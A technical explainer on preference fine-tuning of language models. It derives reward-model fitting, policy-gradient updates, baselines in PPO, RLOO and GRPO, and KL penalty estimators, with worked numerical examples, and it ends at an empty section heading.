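# How learned reward models steer a language model's parameters in preference fine-tuning

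## What a reward model is and where it enters training

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it late, to a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. In the standard form, people or another AI system compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers then train the language model that users will eventually talk to so that its answers score higher. When people make the comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine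 learning.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, normally starts from a reward that somebody can write down. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem with no given reward. Each move appends a bit of text, but no rule assigns a number to a helpful reply or a good summary. Developers therefore have to build the reward from data, and the resulting score is a proxy that can differ from an answer's true quality.

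### Tokens, gradients and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The model draws the next token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

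$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For any prompt, then, the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. From here on, "the policy" means the language model in training.

The symbol $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, or weights: the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine its logits. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter, and training repeatedly takes a small step against it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It works backwards from the loss, multiplying derivatives as it goes, which is the chain rule from calculus.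 Take a "network" with one weight $w$ that computes $v = 3w$ and then a loss $L = (v-5)^2$. At $w = 2$, $v$ is 6 and the loss is 1. The second step has derivative $dL/dv = 2(v-5) = 2$, the first has $dv/dw = 3$, and so

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{dL}{dv}\cdot\frac{dv}{dw} = 2 \times 3 = 6.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves to 1.94 and the loss falls to about 0.67. A real network has a much longer chain of operations, and the method works only if each one has a usable derivative.

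### The stages, and whose weights move

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) is the classic account of the whole procedure. It describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, and most later descriptions present the steps in the same order.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers gather prompts with example answers and train the pretrained model to predict each answer token by token. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

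Developers next collect comparisons, without changing any weights. A model, typically the one that SFT produced, writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge chooses among them or ranks them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) notes that comparisons can come not only from paid annotators but also from user votes on sites such as Reddit and from language models that rank other models' outputs. In one of its example pairs, about whether garlic helps with colds, the annotator preferred an answer that it can help "but may make you stink" to one calling it perhaps among the best natural antibiotics, and the label records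 that choice without the reasons for it.

To build the reward model, developers then take a copy of the SFT model and replace its final layer, which produces logits, with a layer that has a single output. The new layer computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, usually those at the last token of the answer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues). Gradient descent on the comparisons adjusts the new layer and normally the rest of the network. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it helps train. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their policies, including one with 175 billion parameters, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

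In the last stage, policy optimisation, the policy starts from the SFT weights. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. A second copy of the SFT model stays frozen as the reference model, so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. Lambert notes that PPO adds a fourth network, a value model, which estimates the final score from a partly written answer and is also trained during the run.

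| Stage | Weights that change | Networks in use but frozen | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The language model | None | Prompts with example answers |
| Collecting comparisons | None | The model or models that write the answers | Prompts, then judges' choices |
| Fitting the reward model | The reward model | None | Comparisons |
| Optimising the policy | The policy; in PPO also the value model | The reward model and the reference model | Prompts alone |

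Developers can repeat the last three stages, collecting comparisons on the improved policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons used answers from SFT models. Strictly, on-policy answers come from the policy in its current state. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, explains that people who work on preference tuning also use the term for answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, such as the SFT model.

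Training recipes have become more complex since 2022. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, and combined such checks with preference reward models only in the final stage. Several 2026 models were each distilled from a set of specialist models. In a leading lab's pipeline, a learned reward model is now one of several sources of reward. The division of labour in the table still applies where developers use one.

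### Fitting scores to comparisons

A comparison contains no score, only a winner. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength $r$ and that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

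The score gap is the log of the odds that A is preferred. The predicted chance that A is preferred is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

Real judges disagree often enough that the middle of this range matters. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two judges who each independently prefer A with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every pair were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would therefore correspond to a $p$ of about 84% and a score gap of about 1.6. The pairs surely varied in difficulty, so this is only a rough estimate of the typical gap.

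To fit the reward model, developers choose its weights $\phi$ to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

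A step against this gradient raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The factor in front is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so the pairs it ranks wrongly move the weights most. The factor is 0.73 when the model scores the loser 1 point above the winner, and 0.05 when it scores the winner 3 points above the loser. Ordinary backpropagation works here because both answers are fixed text and every step between the reward model's weights, the two scores and the loss is differentiable.

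The factor never reaches zero, so a network that has memorised a pair can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two scores. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model at first overfitted even in one pass. Their labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the team had shuffled all the pairs together, so each answer turned up in several separate updates. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element.

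### Only differences within a prompt mean anything

Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$. The constant cancels in the difference,

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

so every predicted preference, and the loss, stay exactly as they were. The constant can be different for each prompt. Comparisons between answers to one prompt therefore cannot settle whether a score of 4 there is better than a score of 2 on some other prompt. A reward model will still produce such numbers, and they may even be roughly comparable because one network computes them all, but nothing in the training data enforces it. Anyone who reads a dashboard of average scores by prompt category should keep this in mind.

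Developers often set the overall level of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by a constant so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Unlike shifting the scores, rescaling them changes the loss, because it changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling every score, for example, turns a predicted 73% into 88%.

### What policy optimisation aims at

With the reward model frozen, developers look for policy weights $\theta$ that maximise

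$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected score of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Jurafsky and Martin warn that without the penalty the model will typically forget much of what it learnt in pretraining as it is trained to raise the score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty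 keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So the ideal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

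The ideal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives the first 90% and the second 10%, and the second scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy gives the second answer 23%, at a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 45%, at 0.41 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 99.96%, at 2.3 nats. Raising an answer's score by $\beta$ multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.7. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling the spread of the reward model's scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$, and a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be badly wrong for another. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy, because the constant multiplies every term in $Z(x)$ by the same factor and cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues state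 as lemmas that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Training instead moves the policy toward $\pi^*$ in small steps and usually stops well short of it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly and for how long training moves the policy toward higher scores. A lower $\beta$, a higher learning rate or more updates all increase it. More pressure generally raises the score, but past some point true quality can level off or fall, which is called over-optimisation.

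The score plays different roles in reward-model training and policy optimisation. To fit the reward model, developers differentiate the score with respect to the reward model's own weights $\phi$ and use that derivative to update them. During policy optimisation, $\phi$ stays fixed and the policy's weights $\theta$ change. Because $\theta$ does not appear in the reward model, it affects the score only by changing which answers the policy is likely to write. Those answers are strings of sampled tokens, and ordinary gradients cannot pass back through a sampled token, as Lambert notes in the lecture slides *Course Prereqs*. The usual method for text therefore treats the score as a plain number and uses it to weight a change in the answer's log-probability. Two reward models with different weights and architectures would contribute the same thing to the policy's update if they gave the same scores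 to the same batch of answers.

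## Turning scores into a parameter update

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It writes answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3. The expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1. The scores are fixed, so training can raise this average only by moving probability between answers. We can use the same calculus to work out how much to move, both for these three answers and for a language model with far too many possible answers to list. We leave out the KL penalty for now and add it once the rest is in place.

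### The log-derivative identity

For one prompt, the expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y).$$

Each $r(y)$ is a constant as far as the policy's weights are concerned, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y).$$

Nobody can add up this sum for a real model. Nor can anyone estimate it by sampling as it stands, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$ is not a probability distribution, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 3*. A small identity fixes the problem. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) / \pi_\theta(y)$, and therefore

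$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Substituting this into the sum puts $\pi_\theta(y)$ back in front as a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big].$$

This is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers, computing $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ for each, and taking the mean. The code doesn't need to weight each term by $\pi_\theta(y)$, because likely answers already appear in the batch more often.

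The result is the score-function gradient, also known as the policy gradient or REINFORCE. Here "score" is the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, not the reward model's output. This vector has one entry for each weight in the policy, and a step along it makes answer $y$ more likely. The reward $r(y)$ only changes the length of the step and, if negative, reverses its direction.

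Lambert shows that this takes about three lines of code. The program adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, multiplies the sum by the answer's weight, flips the sign and averages over the batch. Backpropagation from the result then runs only through the policy. The result is a loss only in the sense that it has the right gradient, so a falling loss curve is not evidence that the policy is improving.

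### The three answers, worked through

We treat the three logits as the policy's only parameters. For a softmax, the derivative of answer $i$'s log-probability with respect to logit $j$ is $1 - \pi(j)$ when $i = j$ and $-\pi(j)$ otherwise. Each row below shows what one sampled answer contributes to the gradient on the logits of A, B and C.

| Sampled answer | Probability | $\nabla \log \pi$ | Times the score | Times (score − 1.1) |
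|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02) |
| B | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.55, −0.77, 0.22) |
| C | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−1.5, −0.9, 2.4) | (−0.95, −0.57, 1.52) |
| Weighted average | | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38) | (−0.05, −0.33, 0.38) |

The exact gradient is −0.05 for A's logit, −0.33 for B's and +0.38 for C's. Each entry equals the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. For C, this is 0.2 × (3 − 1.1) = 0.38. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.483, 0.219 and 0.297, and raises the expected score from 1.10 to about 1.38.

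Answer A loses probability because its score of 1, though positive, is below the mean of 1.1. When raw scores are the weights, each sample of A still makes A more likely. A's probability falls overall only because the rarer but much larger updates from C reduce it by more. A policy trained this way on small batches will often move in the wrong direction for a while.

Adding 10 to every score raises the mean to 11.1 but changes neither the distances from the mean nor the exact gradient. The expected update therefore does not depend on the overall level of a prompt's scores, which the comparisons do not determine anyway.

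### Baselines

The sampled update does depend on that level, though. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the score before using it as a weight. Doing so leaves the expected gradient alone, provided $b$ does not depend on which answer the policy sampled:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

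The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, as the third column of the table shows. The advantage is an answer's score minus its baseline, and from here on it is the weight on that answer's update.

Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. For the three answers, the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, is about 1.70 with raw scores and 0.74 with the mean score as the baseline. Adding 10 to every score raises the variance to about 79 without a baseline but leaves it at 0.74 with one. If a reward model's scores happened to centre on 10, training without a baseline would be almost useless, for a reason unrelated to the answers.

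A prompt-specific baseline matters because an average over the whole batch removes the general level of the scores but leaves the differences in level between prompts, which the comparisons never determined. With a batch average, every answer to a high-scoring prompt would get a positive weight, even the bad ones. PPO, RLOO and GRPO, the main algorithms in use, differ largely in how they estimate the typical score for a prompt.

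### PPO: a learned baseline and a clipped ratio

PPO gets its estimate from a value model, which is trained by regression on the scores that answers receive. Because the value model predicts the final score again after every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage.

Say answer C consists of three tokens. The value model predicts 1.1 before the first token, 1.0 once that token is written and 2.5 after the next, and the reward model finally gives 3. The prediction moved by −0.1, then +1.5, then +0.5. Write $\delta_t$ for the change at token $t$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the changes as

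$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is its own change, so the opening token is slightly discouraged although the answer turned out well. With $\lambda = 1$, each token gets the final score minus the prediction just before it, which gives advantages of 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default, which here yields about 1.78, 1.98 and 0.50. According to Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a low $\lambda$ gives steadier estimates but passes on the value model's mistakes, while $\lambda = 1$ is unbiased but noisy.

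PPO's other component deals with reuse. Generating answers is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the answers no longer come from the current policy. PPO therefore works with the ratio $\rho_t$ between the probability a token has now and the probability it had when the policy wrote it. For each token it maximises

$$\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\; 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0,\\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\; 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

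with $\varepsilon$ typically around 0.2. As Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, point out, the advantage in this formula is a constant and the gradient comes entirely from the ratio. Since $\nabla \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ and the ratio starts at 1, the first step is the ordinary score-function step.

If each of the three answers is treated as one token, C's ratio after the first step is 0.297/0.2, or about 1.49. Its advantage is positive and its ratio is already above 1.2, so the objective is flat there and C contributes nothing to a second step. B has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.73, below 0.8, so it contributes nothing either. Only A, with a ratio of 0.97, still has a gradient. If B had become more likely instead, it would still have a gradient too, because the formula removes the gradient only for tokens that have already moved far enough in the intended direction.

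The "old" policy in the ratio is the policy that generated the current batch, so it changes throughout the run, unlike the reference model. The clip fraction on most training dashboards counts every token whose ratio is outside the range, including tokens that still have a nonzero gradient. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, whether or not the scores are good, so a bad reward model can still move it a long way over a thousand batches.

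PPO is useful because it gives token-level advantages and needs only one answer per prompt. But it also needs a value model, typically another network the size of the policy, which must be held in memory and trained. Lambert says research has not established how best to build a value model from a language model.

### RLOO and GRPO: baselines from the other answers

If the policy writes several answers to each prompt, their scores are enough to compute a baseline. For example, it might write four answers that score 1, 0, 3 and 0.

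RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others. For the answer that scored 3, the others average 1/3, so its advantage is 2.67. The four advantages are 0, −1.33, 2.67 and −1.33. Leaving an answer's own score out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that answer, as the zero-mean proof requires, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

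$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about 0, −0.82, 1.63 and −0.82. (PyTorch's default standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which gives 0, −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71.) GRPO then uses the advantages with PPO's clipped ratio.

Including an answer's own score in the mean is harmless because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 3/4 for a group of four, which a slightly higher learning rate undoes. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. If all four scores shrink a hundredfold, to 0.01, 0, 0.03 and 0, RLOO's advantages also shrink a hundredfold, while GRPO's stay at 0, −0.82, 1.63 and −0.82.

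Dividing by the spread of the scores is a hazard with a learned reward model. If four answers are equally good and their scores differ only by noise in the second decimal place, GRPO still computes advantages of ordinary size and trains the policy on that noise. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, 0.0001 in Lambert's example, but it has little effect unless the spread is about that small. The problem is less common with an answer checker, because four correct answers tie exactly and all get an advantage of zero, while a reward model's scores almost never tie.

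Dividing by the group's standard deviation still has benefits. It makes the learning rate and the balance against a KL penalty in the loss independent of the scale of the reward model's scores, so neither needs retuning when a new reward model uses a different scale. It also favours rare successes. With eight answers and scores of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO, against 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes the division because it inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, where most answers get the same score. Lambert objects that these groups may come from the hardest prompts, and that one success in eight may be the most useful signal in the batch. That argument depends on the success being real, so it is much stronger when the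 scores come from a maths checker than from a reward model.

A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, as many PPO implementations do. The update then no longer depends on the reward model's scale, and a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores still gets a small weight.

### One score for many tokens

RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage. They can do this because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so multiplying the sum by a weight multiplies each term by it. This still seems crude, because if one false sentence gives a long answer a negative advantage, the update makes all of the answer's tokens less likely, including the correct ones.

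*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a single score for the whole answer does not bias the gradient, assuming the score is the sum of unknown true rewards for each token. The expected gradient is the same as the token rewards would give. Any reward earned before a given token was already fixed when the policy chose that token, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average, by the zero-mean identity. This leaves the reward from that token onwards, which is the part the token could affect.

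The theorem describes averages, so the title overstates the result. Correct sentences that appear in bad answers regain their probability only when they also appear in good ones, which can take a great many samples when answers are thousands of tokens long. Per-token baselines can reduce this noise. He and colleagues themselves conjecture that PPO has a theoretical edge over GRPO and RLOO, partly because its baseline is more accurate.

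Some evidence suggests that training should treat tokens differently. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on only the 20% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain did about as well as training on all of them, while training on the other 80% did markedly worse. The uncertain tokens tend to occur where the reasoning could go in different directions. Yao and colleagues' own method sorts tokens into eight groups by the difficulty of the prompt, whether the answer was correct, and the policy's uncertainty, and treats each group differently. It beat a strong GRPO-style baseline by 8.6 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 6.7 on AIME 2025. These were all maths tasks with checkable answers, and the method still starts from one advantage per answer. I would not assume that the same tokens matter when a reward model scores tone or helpfulness.

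How the program averages over tokens also affects the update. The derivation calls for a plain sum over an answer's tokens, but standard GRPO divides each answer's sum by its length. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Long bad answers are therefore penalized less per token, and the policy can drift toward longer answers even if length doesn't affect the reward. But short good answers are reinforced more per token than long ones, so the net effect depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Two common alternatives weight all tokens equally. DAPO, another GRPO variant, divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length. If answers grow longer during training, this setting is worth checking before the reward model.

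### Where the KL term goes

That leaves the KL penalty. The divergence is an average over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. The simplest estimate, known as k1, is the difference in log-probability:

$$k_1 = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

PPO and RLOO conventionally subtract the penalty from the reward. In PPO, each token's reward is $-\beta k_1$, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this layout as the usual one. RLOO sums the penalties over the answer and subtracts the total from the answer's score. Both methods treat the penalty as a constant, like the score, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

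These sound like two ways of writing the same thing, and they are not. The KL divergence depends on the policy twice, through the size of the log-ratio and through which answers the policy samples. Its gradient therefore has two parts. For any unbiased estimate $k$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big].$$

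Putting the estimate in the reward computes the term weighted by $k$, while putting it in the loss computes the term containing $\nabla_\theta k$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that k1 gives exactly the right gradient when it is in the reward. In the loss, k1 applies no penalty on average and only adds noise, because its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero.

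The usual choice for GRPO is a different estimate, k3:

$$k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

The k3 estimator has the same average as k1 and usually less variance, so it is useful to plot. When k3 is used in the loss, however, its expected gradient for a single token is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularisation incidental and consider it a bug.

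The two penalties lead to different policies. With the three answers' original probabilities as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the results are similar: the intended penalty gives about 24% for A, 5% for B and 71% for C, and the swapped one gives 22%, 9% and 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the intended penalty leaves A and B with a combined probability of a few billionths. The swapped one leaves them with a combined 3.5%, because it grows without limit as the policy's probability for an answer that the reference model would give approaches zero.

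The swapped penalty is weaker against answers the reference model would almost never write, and this weakness matters more for reward models. Suppose the reference model would write some odd answer once in a million tries, and the policy learns to write it half the time. The intended KL divergence is 6.2 nats, while the swapped one is 0.69 and would be about the same if the answer were another million times rarer. The KL penalty is supposed to guard against the policy discovering such answers, so I think the swapped version is the wrong default for training on a learned score.

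The usual token-by-token KL penalty in the loss also doesn't account for how each token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the KL at later positions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the missing term. PPO's return and RLOO's answer-level total both include later penalties automatically.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used each combination to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems.

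| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | The intended KL gradient | Stable, best final accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ tried |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped KL, token by token | Stable, lower final accuracy |

At $\beta = 0.05$, using k1 in the reward outperformed using k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gains were 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues examined how far each policy had drifted and how varied its outputs were, but found no explanation for the gains.

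The choice matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with a correct KL gradient and with k3 in the loss, and both reached about the same reward for a given amount of drift. The results differed when they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was initially very different from it. k3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens did best. Putting the KL term in the loss does make the advantages easier to read, because they contain only the reward model's scores. Much GRPO code also does this already, which I suspect explains most of its popularity.

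### What recent runs use

Most published work from 2025 and 2026 uses group baselines instead of a value model, with GRPO and its variants dominant for reasoning tasks. Many runs take a single gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1, clipping has no effect, and PPO and GRPO reduce to the plain score-function gradient with different advantages. Other runs take more steps. According to Lambert, DAPO takes 16 per batch, and Tülu 3 used four for its smaller models but only one at 405 billion parameters to keep training stable.

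KL penalties have become less common, mainly because so much training now uses checkable answers, which give the policy less to exploit. Lambert gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example, and Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL loss. In their on-policy runs, a larger $\beta$ consistently lowered accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task no penalty worked best. But the penalty can also stabilize training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without one got worse as training went on when the only reward came at the end of the answer. Shah and colleagues found that when the answers came from a policy several updates out of date, adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized runs that were otherwise unstable. None of this evidence is about learned reward models, and Lambert still considers the KL penalty critical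 there.

Training on out-of-date answers is now normal. Large runs also generate text on one set of machines and compute gradients on another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to a token even with identical weights, because their numerical code differs. With either mismatch, the zero-mean proof behind baselines no longer holds, because it assumes that the program samples from the same distribution it differentiates. Suppose the sampling machines give A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, while the training machines have the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is then (−0.05, 0, 0.05) instead of zero. Adding 10 to every raw score now adds (−0.5, 0, 0.5) to the expected gradient, which is larger than the true signal.

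A group baseline removes most of that for the prompt as a whole, but not in the middle of an answer, where a promising opening makes the expected advantage positive whatever token comes next. Most open-source libraries therefore multiply each token's update by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability, capped at a value such as 2 so that no single token dominates. Score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin published in 2026, instead subtracts the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under the sampling distribution at every token, and developers can combine it with the capped ratio. Lambert reports that many leading labs are rumoured to use score centring.

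## Where the chain rule applies and where it stops

Preference training works partly like an error that starts at the reward model and flows back through the policy, as error flows back from a loss. Tracing a single update backward shows which part of this comparison is right.

In the three-answer example, answer C has an advantage of 1.9, so the program computes the loss $-1.9 \log \pi_\theta(C)$ and starts backpropagation there. The derivatives on the logits of A, B and C are 0.95, 0.57 and −1.52. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule from the logits through every layer of the policy to its weights. These are the same operations as in supervised fine-tuning, where the factor would be 1 instead of 1.9. Davis and Recht (2025) also write in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning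 on outputs that the model wrote itself.

Backpropagation does not reach two further steps of the forward computation, in which the program sampled C from the policy's distribution and the reward model scored it 3. That score enters the loss as a constant. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes the sampled variable as blocking the path from the weights to the score. Nothing after the sampling step has to be differentiable, or even known. The paper also proves that the resulting estimate still equals the gradient of the expected score on average, so the block does not make the method an approximation. However, the block makes the analogy with a loss fail in several ways.

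### Sampling is a step function

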